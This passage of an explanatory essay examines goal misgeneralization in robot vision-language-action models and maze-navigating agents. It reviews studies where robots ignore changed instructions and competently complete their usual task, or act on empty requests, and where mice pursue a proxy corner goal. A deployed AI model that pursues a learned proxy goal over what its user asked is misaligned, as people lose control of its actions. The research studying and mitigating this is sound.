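There is some evidence of a real loss of skill. When a ramekin replaced a plate in the scene, π0's grasp rate for a coke can fell from 90% to 57%, even though the grip it needed was the same. Its approach rate also fell, from 100% to 78%, but among trials in which it approached the can, the share with a grasp still fell from 90% to 73%. Fang and colleagues take such swings as a sign that these networks tie their movements too closely to the rest of the scene.

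### When aim failed first

Adding clutter to the hint produced a different pattern. The coke can gives the cleanest comparison, because π0 still handled it fairly well. Clutter worsened π0's aim at the can but hardly changed its execution. With the hint alone, π0 approached the can in 99% of trials and succeeded in 55% of those. With clutter added, it approached the can in 82% of trials and succeeded in 53% of those.

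The carrot task had a stronger distraction, a toy bunny. With only the hint about a rabbit's favorite vegetables, π0 approached the carrot in 88% of trials. When the bunny was also on the table, π0 approached the carrot in 33% of trials and moved some other object in 51%.

An orange caused even more trouble in a task that named the target object. Asked to put the orange juice on a plate, π0 approached the juice carton in 88% of trials when no orange was present. With an orange nearby, it approached the carton in 1.4% of trials and moved another object in 78%. This task accounts for the entire drop in approach rate in the first table's clutter row, and it is the one missing from that row in the second table. In the other five clutter tasks, π0 approached the right object almost every time.

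π0 could have bumped the other object by accident, but it moved another object in no more than 3% of trials in any of those five tasks, so accidents are unlikely to explain a rate of 78%. The robot had some skill left and directed it at the wrong thing.

Fang and colleagues also questioned PaliGemma, the image-and-text network on which π0 builds, before it had any robot training. Shown the scene with the bunny, PaliGemma could work out that the hint meant the carrot. This fits Soares's distinction between knowing what someone wants and acting on it. But robot training may equally well have erased the knowledge, which is closer to Fang and colleagues' interpretation. A few questions to the original network are not enough to show which explanation is right.

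### What an approach reveals

A gripper can come within 5 cm of an object for reasons unrelated to the instruction. Most INT-ACT scenes without clutter contain only the object to move and its destination, so a robot that had learned to ignore language and reach for whatever it could pick up would still get a high approach score. The clutter tasks are more informative because they include other objects the robot could reach for, but the researchers did not test whether it would switch when asked for one of them in the same scene.

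An arm may also pass close to an object by accident, and the measure counts a close pass at any moment in the trial. Suppose the object can be anywhere in a 40 cm by 30 cm space. A gripper that comes down once at a random point has less than a 7% chance of landing within 5 cm of the object. A gripper that sweeps lengthwise through the middle, just above the table, passes within 5 cm of a third of the possible positions. A clumsy arm that wanders for the whole trial could pass that close to even more of them.

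Fang and colleagues do not report how often an arm would pass their test by accident, but some of their results suggest that this would not happen routinely. The smaller Octo model never came near the juice carton in the trials without clutter, and π0 almost never did when the orange was there. Accidental passes must have been rare in those layouts, but they could be more common where the object lies between the arm and its destination.

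A replayed movement could also pass, but it would probably miss the object in some of the 24 arrangements. Replay alone is therefore a poor explanation for scores near 100% unless the arrangements are very similar. A tester could check whether replay would work by taking the arm's path from one arrangement and counting how many times it would have come within 5 cm of the object in the other 23.

The measure can also make aim look worse than it is. SpatialVLA approached the carrot in every trial when the destination was a plate, but in only 21% of trials when the destination was a keyboard. It did not move any other object in the keyboard trials, so the drop is not evidence that it had started pursuing something else. Adding clutter to the same scene raised its approach rate to 50%, which is hard to explain as an improvement in its goals. Most of the keyboard trials are better classed as unrevealed,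 because something about the unfamiliar scene apparently disrupted the arm before it approached the carrot.

Octo's scores are hard to interpret for the same reason. The larger version approached the right object in 75% of trials on the original tasks and in 35% with new objects to move, while its success rate fell from 8% to 2%. Its aim may have failed to generalize, unlike π0's, perhaps because Octo lacked an image-and-text network. But it succeeded in only 8% of trials even on the original tasks, so it may just as well have been too clumsy to get within 5 cm of the right object.

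### Changed cameras, starting poses and layouts

New objects are only one way to make a scene unfamiliar. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, varied the conditions of the LIBERO tasks along seven dimensions and tested ten models, counting variants. They recorded whether each robot succeeded but did not measure its aim separately. The changes to the camera, the arm's starting pose and the layout of the objects are the most relevant here:

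| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | New starting pose | New layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 70.4% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 70.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 77.1% |

Of these changes, varying the arm's starting pose comes closest to testing motor skill alone. The researchers altered the arm's joint angles but kept the objects and the instruction the same. Since the cues to the goal had not changed, it is reasonable to suspect that the robots still headed for the right object but could not adapt their movements. A success rate cannot confirm this, because the arm appears in the camera image and an unfamiliar pose might trigger a movement towards something else.

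Moving the camera changes where everything appears in the picture, which could disrupt both aim and execution. OpenVLA-OFT also uses a camera on the robot's wrist, which shows objects from close to the gripper. In trials with a moved camera, the version with the wrist camera succeeded 59.7% of the time, and a version without it succeeded 16.8% of the time. A close view probably helps the arm correct its approach and line up a grasp, but it may also help the network identify the object.

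The layout changes included adding extra objects and moving the ones the task required. For five of the models, including π0, extra objects reduced success only slightly. Fei and colleagues first took this as a sign that the models attend to the right object. But extra objects also wouldn't affect a robot replaying a movement towards a fixed spot, unless they blocked its path. When the researchers moved the required objects instead, success fell sharply, and they concluded that the models had memorized positions. Success despite extra objects is therefore poor evidence of good aim unless the model has also been tested with the target moved.

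More varied training recovered only part of the lost performance. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings of successful attempts in altered scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting poses.

Newer models have exceeded these figures. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that its robot-control model achieved 96.2% success from changed starting poses and 87.8% across all seven kinds of change, 2.1 points above π0.5. A high score is weaker evidence of generalization if the training demonstrations already include changed poses. Even so, the extreme sensitivity to starting pose that Fei and colleagues found in 2025 was not a permanent limit for such robots.

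### Homes the robot had never seen

*π0.5* (2025), the paper that introduced the VLA of that name, reports tests in physical rooms rather than on simulated tables. The developers tested two kinds of wheeled, two-armed robot in mock rooms and three real homes, none of which had appeared in the training data. The robots put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket. In the real homes, these jobs often took two to five minutes.

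The scoring for these jobs gives partial credit, such as one point for picking up a dish and another for getting it into the sink. The score shows how far the robot got but gives little evidence of what it was trying to do, since a dish left on the counter earns no points whether the robot ignored it or kept trying and failing to grasp it.

Another experiment, in two unseen kitchens, comes closer to measuring aim and execution separately, as a test of the thesis requires. The robot faced five objects, such as tongs, scissors and a can opener, and had to put the requested one in a drawer or sink. The testers placed that object farther away than the others, so a robot that could not understand the request would choose correctly only about 20% of the time. They recorded how often the robot selected the requested object and how often it put that object in the right place. Unlike most INT-ACT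 scenes, this setup has several objects to choose from and a known success rate for guessing.

Target selection and execution both improved as the developers increased the number of places in the training data from 3 to 104. Both improved faster for familiar kinds of object than for kinds the robot had never handled, such as a funnel or safety goggles. Because broader experience improved both, it is hard to say that either one is the part that generalizes.

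For π0.5, entering a new home also no longer hurt performance much. The developers trained a comparison model on data from the test homes, and it did household jobs about as well as the model trained on data from 104 other places. If familiarity with the home adds so little, there is little lost performance to attribute to either aim or skill. The robot still made mistakes of both kinds. It struggled with unfamiliar drawer handles, and it sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away, which the developers blame on the part of the model that chooses the next step.

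The most useful result for the generalization thesis comes from removing parts of π0.5's training data. Without images and text from the web, the model did significantly worse at following requests for unfamiliar kinds of object, but its scores on the household jobs did not change significantly. Without data from other robots, it did worse at both. Identifying a funnel apparently depends more on web data than moving dishes does. Developers can improve the two abilities separately, so which one generalizes better to a new kitchen may depend largely on what data they collected.

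### Recognizing an object or pursuing a goal

To show that a robot kept its goal when its skill failed, an experiment must include something else the robot could have approached. Many INT-ACT scenes contain only one object to pick up. A high approach rate in such a scene shows that the robot can find and approach an unfamiliar can, but almost any goal involving the can would produce the same movement.

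Finding the can is also easier than grasping it for a network trained on so many pictures, and the scoring adds to the difference. An approach can be 5 cm off and still count, but a gripper that is 5 cm off will usually miss the can. With a 1 cm threshold, π0's aim would score worse, and the gap between its aim and its execution would shrink without any change in its behaviour.

These results mostly show that locating an object is easier than handling it, so they give Millidge's view little support, even though they seem to fit it at first. When INT-ACT added a distracting object, such as an orange beside the juice, the robot's aim became much worse, but its arm could still move things. This is closer to what we would expect if capabilities generalize further than goals, but INT-ACT did not require the robot to do anything competent with the wrong object. Moving an orange is some evidence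 of skill, but much weaker evidence than completing the wrong task would be.

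## Familiar scenes with changed instructions, where robots skilfully do the wrong task

In INT-ACT, a new object or destination changed both the movement a robot had to make and the cues to its goal. Testers can avoid most of this problem by keeping the table, lighting and objects as they were in the training demonstrations and changing only the request. The robot should then still move skilfully.

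Changing the instruction but keeping the scene separates two cues that always agreed in training, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. A robot that follows the instruction will switch tasks, while one that follows the scene will carry on with the old task, probably well enough for a tester to recognize it. A variant keeps the requests familiar but puts a familiar object where a different one used to be, so only the pairing of object and place is new.

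### New requests in old scenes

*When Vision Overrides Language* introduces LIBERO-CF (the letters stand for "counterfactual"), a set of 50 new tasks in LIBERO scenes. Some requests name an object that was only part of the background in training, or a different object from the scene's usual one. Others set a longer job or name an object that the fine-tuning demonstrations never contained. The researchers ran each model 50 times on each task. For both the requested task and the scene's old task, they recorded whether the gripper touched the object and whether the robot finished the job:

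| Model | Touched requested object | Completed requested task | Touched old task's object | Completed old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 56.1% | 39.3% |

A tester can conclude much more here than in the example of the cup on the floor. π0.5 failed at the requested task in almost 87% of trials, and in about 61% of all trials it completed the old task instead. Even if every other failure was a clumsy attempt at the right task, its behaviour was directed at the wrong task in at least about 61% of trials. For OpenVLA-OFT, that minimum is about 79%. Clumsiness could account for only a small part of these results.

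On the longer jobs, X-VLA completed the requested task more often than the old one, in 47.6% of trials compared with 9.1%.

To check how much the models depended on the instruction, the researchers removed it and ran the original LIBERO tasks. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 69.1% of trials. In the LIBERO-Object suite, where the scene indicates which object the robot should move, its success rate was 98.2% without an instruction and 98.4% with one. In LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene, both OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 fell to about 10%, which is what a robot would score by doing the same task every time.

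In another test, the researchers kept the new requests for background objects but removed the old task's object from the scene. Averaged over OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, the share of trials in which the gripper touched the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and success doubled from 20% to 40%. The robots therefore already had the skill for some of the tasks they had been failing, and the old object had been drawing them away. Part of the gain may instead have come from clearing the arm's path, and most trials still failed even without the old object.

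### Skill that depends on the target

A robot's skill can differ between objects in the same scene. When π0.5 touched the old task's object, it went on to finish the old task about 93% of the time (60.9% divided by 65.6%). When it touched the requested object, it finished the requested task about 43% of the time, by the same calculation.

This difference biases any measure that relies on completed tasks. The old task made up 82% of the tasks π0.5 completed, while the old object received 68% of its touches. Completions exaggerate the robot's preference for the old task because the robot is better at it, as in the earlier example of a robot that handles kettles well and cups badly.

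Some of the gap between 93% and 43% reflects harder requests. π0.5's completion rate was 62% of its touch rate for background objects, but 31% for the longer jobs. Touching an object is also poor evidence that the robot was attempting the task. On the longer jobs, π0.5's touch rates for the two objects add up to 110%, so it touched both in at least a tenth of trials. In some of those, the arm may have brushed the requested object on its way to the old one.

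The results with the old object removed support this suspicion. The ratio of completions to touches rose from 62% to 79% for the same requests and the same network. The network had not become more skilful, so the old object was probably lowering the ratio, either by adding accidental touches or by interfering after a real attempt had begun.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, used a stricter measure. They replaced the object named in LIBERO-Object instructions with another one in the same scene, and counted a trial towards an object only if the robot made a committed approach or tried to handle it. They ran a similar test on physical robots in six scenes. For π0.5, the results were:

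| Setting | Went for requested object | Completed requested task | Went for old object | Completed old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Physical robot | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |

In simulation, π0.5 completed 88% of its attempts at the requested object and 80% at the old one. The gap in skill disappeared, probably because all these objects appear in the LIBERO-Object training data. On the physical robot the gap returned, with 54% for the requested object and 92% for the old one.

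The simulated result comes closest to meeting Shah and colleagues' stricter definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires that the system also be capable of the intended task. π0.5 rarely tried to do what the instruction asked, but it usually succeeded when it tried. However, it may have tried mainly when the requested object was easy to reach, in which case the 88% success rate overstates its skill in the other trials.

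The shapes of the objects also matter. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and one demonstration of each alternative, then tested it on a physical arm. In a scene with a roll of tape, a mustard bottle and a tube of Pringles, the arm picked up the tape in all ten trials when the instruction named it. It succeeded in three of six trials when asked for the mustard and two of eight when asked for the Pringles. With cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, which have the same shape, the gap between the familiar task and the alternatives was much smaller. The arm picked up the familiar Coke in eight of ten trials, the Sprite in six of ten and the Fanta in six of nine.

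An attempted remedy shows how a change in skill can pass for a change in aim. The researchers computed each movement twice, with the instruction and without it, and exaggerated the difference:

a = a(without) + ω × [a(with) − a(without)]

With ω set to 1, this is the ordinary movement. The researchers used 1.5 for π0.5. Completions of the old task fell from 60.9% to 43.5%, but roughly two-thirds of that drop came from the arm failing at the old task more often after touching the old object, rather than from better target selection. Touches of the old object fell only from 65.6% to 59.8%. If the robot had remained as good at finishing the old task after a touch, completions would have fallen to about 55%. The researchers also found that exaggerating the difference too much makes the arm less accurate. The method did help the robot touch the requested object, which it did in 40.5% of trials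 instead of 30.8%, but completions of the requested task rose by less than four points.

### When the request does select the task

In other scenes, VLAs follow instructions reliably, so these results don't show that they simply ignore language. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, tested models in LIBERO-Goal, a suite of ten tasks that share one kitchen but have their own starting arrangements. The researchers gave two versions of GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, the arrangement from one task and the instruction for another. The two versions completed the requested task in 92.0% and 96.0% of trials, about as often as they succeeded when the arrangement and instruction matched. With an empty instruction, they completed the same tasks in only 3.0% and 5.0% of trials, so their success clearly depended on the instruction.

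*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports a similar result for OpenVLA-OFT, according to Jang and colleagues. The model completed the swapped task in 97% of LIBERO-Goal trials but ignored swapped instructions in LIBERO-Object. Jiang and colleagues found that GR00T N1.7 also ignored swapped instructions in LIBERO-Object, where it went for the requested object in 1.3% of trials and the one from the original instruction in 96.5%.

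The contrast probably arises because a network needs the instruction to imitate the LIBERO-Goal demonstrations, whereas in LIBERO-Object the layout already identifies the task. The two GR00T N1.7 results come from different fine-tuned versions of the model, but they suggest that the same design can learn either to follow the instruction or to ignore it, depending on whether its training data required the instruction.

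A few extra demonstrations can help, as moving the coin in 2% of levels did in CoinRun. On four of the physical tasks in *When Vision Overrides Language*, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 trials when its training included no demonstrations of those tasks. It succeeded in 8 with one demonstration of each task and 22 with two, even though each scene's usual task still had 20 demonstrations. The extra demonstrations may have improved the arm's movements as well as its choice of task, and the success rates can't distinguish these effects.

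Results like these are evidence against the idea that wrong-task completion comes with skill. When developers know that a robot could infer the task from the scene alone, they can collect demonstrations that pair the same scene with different tasks. *When Vision Overrides Language* argues that they cannot do this for every request, because users will think of tasks nobody anticipated. On that view, the important test is how robots handle the combinations of scene and instruction that developers miss, and LIBERO-CF is a fair sample of the problem.

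Jiang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify the requested object from the network's internal encoding of the instruction. It was almost always right, both before and after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had not erased the information. This is weak evidence of understanding, though, because the classifier only has to recover a name from an encoding of the sentence that contains it. A network could preserve the words "BBQ sauce" perfectly without connecting them to the right bottle. In one example, the network's attention from those words stayed on the tomato sauce, the scene's usual target, and the arm picked it up.

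Changing the wording of an instruction could disrupt what the robot did without redirecting it to another object. When the researchers replaced the object names in LIBERO-Object instructions with random nouns, π0.5 still did the original task in 96.6% of trials, but this fell to 64.9% when they replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence.

### Acting without a request

Jang and colleagues also gave robots no usable instruction, in which case a sensible robot would wait. They tested six models from 200 starting arrangements and checked after every step whether any of the kitchen's ten tasks was complete. A robot counted as staying still if it touched nothing and its hand moved less than 5 cm. With an empty instruction, none of the six stayed still in a single trial. Five of them completed some task in a large share of trials:

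| Model | Completed some task | Most frequent task |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.0% | Put the bowl on the plate |
| GR00T N1.7 (the researchers' version) | 63.0% | Put the wine bottle on the rack |
| Evo-1 | 56.5% | Put the bowl on the plate |
| GR00T N1.7 (NVIDIA's version) | 43.5% | Put the bowl on top of the cabinet |
| Fast-WAM | 30.5% | Put the bowl on the plate |
| SmolVLA | 2.5% | None |

Fast-WAM is a world-action model, which learns to predict future video as well as movements. All six models faced the same arrangements, so the default task must depend on the model and its training as well as the scene. Even with the same arrangement, the outcome often changed when the researchers changed the random noise that the network uses to generate movements, although the overall rates stayed about the same.

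SmolVLA's 2.5% shows that weak motor skill can confound the results even in a familiar kitchen. Judging by completions, it had no default task, but its gripper touched the stove first in 198 of the 200 trials. It was the weakest of the six with ordinary instructions, succeeding in 75.5% of trials. It may have been attempting one of the stove tasks without the skill to finish it, or it may have learned only to reach towards the stove. Jang and colleagues note that their experiment cannot distinguish a model that has not selected a task from one that is generally weak at completing tasks.

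Instructions that no robot could carry out gave similar results. The researchers gave the two versions of GR00T N1.7 commands like "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red". Both started moving every time. One version completed some kitchen task in 61.0% of trials, and the other did so in 73.0%.

Whether this counts as goal misgeneralization depends on the intended goal. If the developers intended the robot to hold still without a valid request, it competently did something else. But it was never trained to hold still. Every demonstration pairs an instruction with a movement, and some developers delete the moments when the arm isn't moving. The training therefore didn't specify the right response to an empty instruction, and the networks defaulted to familiar tasks.

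To fill the gap, the researchers then replaced 15% of the instructions during fine-tuning with empty text, vague sentences or random letters, and paired these with a command to stay still. They ran the training three times. Given an empty instruction, "do something" or "xxx", the resulting robots never completed a task and almost never touched anything, though in two of the three runs the arm often drifted by more than 5 cm. The robots also kept their skill at ordinary requests. Yet when an instruction named an object that wasn't in the kitchen, all three still started moving and completed some other task in 66% to 70% of trials, slightly more than the version without this training. They had learned to stay still when the text didn't look like a request, but not when the requested object was missing.

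### Familiar objects in unfamiliar places

Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, changed which objects appeared in which places. Their simulated arm faces up to five objects, such as an apple, a mug and a Rubik's cube, and must grasp the one named in the instruction. They trained SmolVLA on demonstrations in which each object appeared in only three of five small regions of the table, then tested it with objects in their other two regions. Both the objects and the regions were familiar, so the new pairings should have been no harder for the arm.

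In each of 100 trials, the researchers recorded whether the arm held the requested object at the end, whether it grasped any object at any point, and whether it finished within 5 cm of the requested one. In separate tests they trained and tested the model with objects anywhere on the table:

| Test | Held requested object | Grasped any object | Ended near requested object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pairings | 44% | 57% | 100% |
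| New pairings | 0% | 31% | 2% |
| Anywhere, one object | 15% | 24% | 38% |
| Anywhere, two objects | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Anywhere, five objects | 2% | 12% | 4% |

Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the robot keeps most of its skill but fails to choose the right object. The test with new pairings partly supports this conclusion. The arm went from always finishing near the requested object to almost never doing so, but its rate of grasping something also fell, by a little less than half.

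An arm that went to one of the five regions at random would finish near the right object about 20% of the time, far more often than the 2% observed. The instruction may have sent the arm to a region where the named object had been in training, which was always the wrong region in this test. An arm that stopped at arbitrary points on the table would also score low, because a circle with a radius of 5 cm covers less than 5% of the workspace. But such an arm would rarely grasp anything, and this one grasped something in 31% of trials.

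The fall from 57% to 31% is still a loss of skill, which the researchers' conclusion does not account for. If the robot had only confused one object with another, it should have grasped something about as often as before. Perhaps it used the grasp it had learned for a mug on whatever now stood in the mug's old place. Grasping any object at any point is also a generous test of skill, because it counts lucky grasps. The researchers describe arms that moved smoothly towards seemingly arbitrary places and occasionally picked something up by chance.

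Skill was fragile even on the familiar pairings. A separate SmolVLA trained with each object confined to a single region held the requested object in 90% of trials and grasped something in 98%. With each object spread over three regions of the same size, those figures were 44% and 57%. Much of the arm's apparent grasping ability seems to have depended on each object staying in one region.

The case for intact skill is weak when objects can be anywhere on the table. With only one object present, the robot could not choose the wrong one, yet it grasped the object at some point in just 24% of trials. Adding a second object cut the rate of grasping anything to 4%. If the robot had kept the same skill and chosen between the two objects at random, it would still have grasped something about 24% of the time.

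The researchers explain the low figure for two objects by saying that fewer objects offer fewer chances of an accidental grasp. That would account for the rise to 12% with five objects, but it also implies that many grasps in crowded scenes are accidents and therefore weak evidence of skill. The drop from 24% to 4% may have another cause. If the network could not tell which object the instruction meant, it may have sent the arm somewhere between the two. It would then have failed to grasp because of poor aim, and counting grasps cannot distinguish poor aim from poor grasping. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 did not help, as SmolVLA then grasped something in 10% of trials.

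A milder change gave the opposite result. When each object kept its own region but the regions grew to 12 by 16 cm, SmolVLA always finished within 5 cm of the requested object, but held it at the end in only 41% of trials. If the objects were spread evenly over their regions, an arm that always went to the middle would finish within 5 cm about 41% of the time, so the arm must have been adjusting to the object's position. The arm went to the right object but often failed to grasp it, as in most of INT-ACT. In this series of experiments, whether aim or execution seemed to generalize further depended on how the researchers had moved the objects.

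### Learned goals and replayed movements

LIBERO-CF shows that changing the instruction often fails to redirect the robot. However, its simulated trials cannot distinguish whether the robot is pursuing a learned goal or replaying a learned movement, because the original target object is still where it was in training.

For the same reason, these scenes test only part of the claim that capabilities generalize further than goals. CoinRun's agent showed that its skill generalized by running and jumping through levels it had never seen, but a robot that repeats its usual task in the usual scene provides no such evidence.

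When researchers have changed the conditions in LIBERO, replay has usually looked like the better explanation. Zhou and colleagues, whose robot closed its gripper on empty air after they removed the object, also moved objects by increasing distances. Even small shifts could leave the arm reaching for the old position, and at large enough shifts, success fell to zero for all three models they tested. The models also struggled to combine tasks. A robot could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on separately, but when given both tasks in one instruction, it consistently failed and replayed fragments of familiar movements. An agent pursuing each result as a goal should manage the sequence more easily than a system that stores one movement per instruction.

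In Emukpere and colleagues' experiment, the robot also seems to have replayed learned motions when given new pairings, though the instruction affected which motion it replayed. The name of an object probably selected a place to reach for, and the arm went there whether or not the object was there. The robots that followed swapped requests in LIBERO-Goal could be doing the same thing, since the objects in that kitchen stay in roughly the same positions. Their success rate of over 90% shows that language selects among trained tasks, but not that the robots would find the bowl if someone moved it across the room.

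The physical trials in *When Vision Overrides Language* may offer the best evidence of a learned goal, because the researchers randomized the objects' positions. When asked for the mustard, π0.5 went for the tape in three of ten trials and picked it up each time. When asked for a basketball, which its fine-tuning had not included, it picked up the familiar cup in three of ten trials. The arm had to adjust to the position of the tape or cup to complete these grasps. This evidence is weaker if the objects had moved only slightly, because a replayed movement with a small correction at the end could also succeed.

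A scene with three identical white cups is harder to interpret. After training mostly on the middle cup, π0.5 picked up that cup without fumbling in 15 of the 20 trials where researchers asked for the left or right one. Because the cups were identical, a preference for one kind of object cannot explain the errors. The model may have learned to pick whichever cup was in the middle, or simply to reach towards the centre of the table.

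In another scene, the usual task was to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When the researchers asked for only the apple, π0.5 went on to add the banana in eight of ten trials. It carried out the whole sequence successfully every time, with the fruit in varied positions, so it was competently doing a longer task than the instruction asked for. Either a goal of getting both fruits onto the tray or a habit of picking up the banana whenever the apple is already there would explain this. Moving the banana far from its usual place after the robot has put down the apple would help to distinguish these explanations.

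## Experiments that take motor skill out of the test

Keeping the scene familiar reduces the motor problem but doesn't remove it, because an arm may still handle one object better than another. Researchers can remove it by studying simulated agents that only step from square to square, or by using a language model to choose what a robot should do and prebuilt skills to carry out the movement. Both methods make the target easier to identify, but they give up part of what made robots an attractive test.

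### A mouse, some cheese and a corner

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three kinds of simulated maze. In the simplest, a mouse crosses a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. It can step up, down, left or right, and every step succeeds unless a wall or the edge of the grid blocks it. The cheese is in the top left corner in most training mazes, so heading for that corner is a proxy goal, meaning one that calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal in most of training but not elsewhere.

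In the second kind of maze, the cheese normally sits on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. It earns a reward only for opening chests, but keys are scarce in training, so picking up every key is a good habit. In the test mazes, keys are plentiful, and the same habit wastes time.

The researchers varied the share of training mazes that distinguish the two goals, testing 0%, 100% and values from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, the agents tended to pursue the proxy goal until these mazes made up about 10% of training in the corner and key versions, but only about 1% in the dish version. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every task.

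If training mazes that separate the goals are rare, they may not be enough to teach the intended one. Suppose the reward in each maze lies between 0 and 1, and α is the share of training mazes that separate the goals. An agent that pursues the proxy goal everywhere falls short of the best possible reward by at most 1 in each of those mazes and by nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. Training rarely finds a perfect agent. If it can stop at any agent whose average reward is within ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at the proxy-seeking agent. The theorem establishes only that training could produce such an agent.

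Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to train against the agent's worst case, measured by regret:

regret of an agent in a maze = best possible return in that maze − the agent's return

The return is the total reward, with later rewards counting slightly less. An adversary program keeps choosing mazes where the agent's regret is high. If the agent ignores the cheese, its regret is high in mazes with the cheese away from the corner, which are the examples it lacked. The strongest version kept agents pursuing the intended goal at every nonzero share the researchers tried, but it relied on a program that calculated each maze's best return exactly. One version that estimated the best return did worse than ordinary training in the key maze.

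### Two checks on a low score

A mouse that never reaches the cheese in a test maze might be heading for the corner or be lost. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran two checks to tell the two cases apart.

The researchers first measured the agents' return in mazes where the real and proxy goals agree. In both cheese versions, it was high for every training method and every mixture of mazes, so the agents could navigate those mazes. Moving the cheese might still have disrupted their navigation, so the researchers also scored behaviour in the test mazes as if the proxy goal had been the real one, although no agent had trained on that reward. Agents that earned little for the cheese earned a lot for the corner or the dish, so they could still navigate well enough to reach the proxy goal.

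Together, the checks separate three cases that all look like failure on the intended goal:

| Reaches the cheese when it is in the corner | Reaches the corner when the cheese is elsewhere | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Usually | Usually | The agent kept its skill and pursues the corner |
| Usually | Rarely | The change disrupted its skill, or it pursues something nobody scored |
| Rarely | Rarely | The agent never learned to solve the mazes |

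The last case came up in the same project, when the researchers also tried training agents to do as well as possible in the mazes with the lowest returns. An adversary that picks mazes for their low returns favours ones that no agent can solve, such as those with the cheese walled off, and the resulting agents were not capable in any maze. Their low scores on the intended goal are better described as capability failure, but a tester who looked only at those scores could have mistaken the agents for corner-seekers.

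The checks are less clear-cut in the key maze, where a proxy goal is hard to define. The researchers counted the keys the mouse carried. At most three chests could be opened in a test maze, so a mouse with more than three keys was probably collecting too many, though it may have picked up some that lay on its way. Agents trained only with plentiful keys also did not do well when keys were scarce, so a change of conditions can affect performance even when every step is sure to work.

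Some test mazes have no path to the cheese, so a perfect score is impossible. The researchers therefore used agents trained only on mazes like the test mazes as a benchmark. The benchmark also bears on Shah and colleagues' stricter definition, which requires that the system be capable of the intended goal. The same network could reach the moved cheese once its training included enough examples, so the task the corner-seeking agents faced was not beyond the network's abilities.

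### Why the checks are harder on a robot arm

Someone testing robots could copy both checks. In the first, they would ask for the object that the robot's training already favours. In the second, they would ask for a new task and record whether the robot completed the old one, as is done in some tests of VLAs in familiar scenes.

The mouse needs the same four steps to reach the corner as to reach the cheese, so skill at one is good evidence of skill at the other. But a robot that can lift a kettle may be unable to lift a cup, so the tester has to measure its skill with each.

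The simulator also records everything, so researchers can score behaviour against any goal they can express as a reward. In a real kitchen, someone has to decide which objects to track or judge the video afterwards. Researchers can also easily compute the best route through a small maze, but no program can calculate how often a perfect controller would grasp a given cup with a given gripper.

Maze experiments are also quicker to run than robot experiments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested each agent on 256 mazes of each kind, and an ordinary training run for a cheese maze took about 40 minutes on one graphics processor. That was fast enough for them to train a separate set of agents just to find out what score was achievable. Doing the same with a physical robot would mean collecting new demonstrations in the test kitchen and then running hundreds of trials.

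### Preferences that training leaves open

The researchers planned the corner and the dish as rival goals in advance. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines more broadly what an agent pursues when its training doesn't determine the choice. Brown and Young trained agents to reach a single object, such as a red cross, in 8-by-8 mazes. Twelve agents each learned to reach one of 12 objects, which combined three colours and four shapes. Another 96 learned one object and then a second, bringing the total to 108. For a later analysis, Brown and Young trained 190 more agents with a distracting object in the maze.

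They then put two objects in each maze, drawn from a set of 24 that included a colour and two shapes absent from training. They ran an agent through 100 mazes for each of the 276 possible pairs and recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. Testing a single agent therefore took 27,600 trials, far more than anyone is likely to run on a physical arm.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to score each object for each agent, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. Excluding near-ties, 89.73% of the predictions were right. Accidents could not easily produce this result, because the objects were in random places and an agent that blundered into them would have reached both about equally often.

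Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses attracted them most and black attracted them least, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Preferences from earlier training also persisted. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two training objects shared a feature, agents learned a weaker preference for the new feature. For example, training on a red cross after a red diamond strengthened an agent's preference for red, but gave it a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross.

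Brown and Young could predict much of this from the training history. Their model gives each object a value v, which is a sum over its colour and shape, and sets the probability that an agent reaches the object when it is alone in the maze to

P(reaches object) = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

Each stage of training pushes the value of its object towards a fixed level, which also changes the values of similar objects. The model uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases, or 79.03% when the researchers ignored trials where the agent reached neither object.

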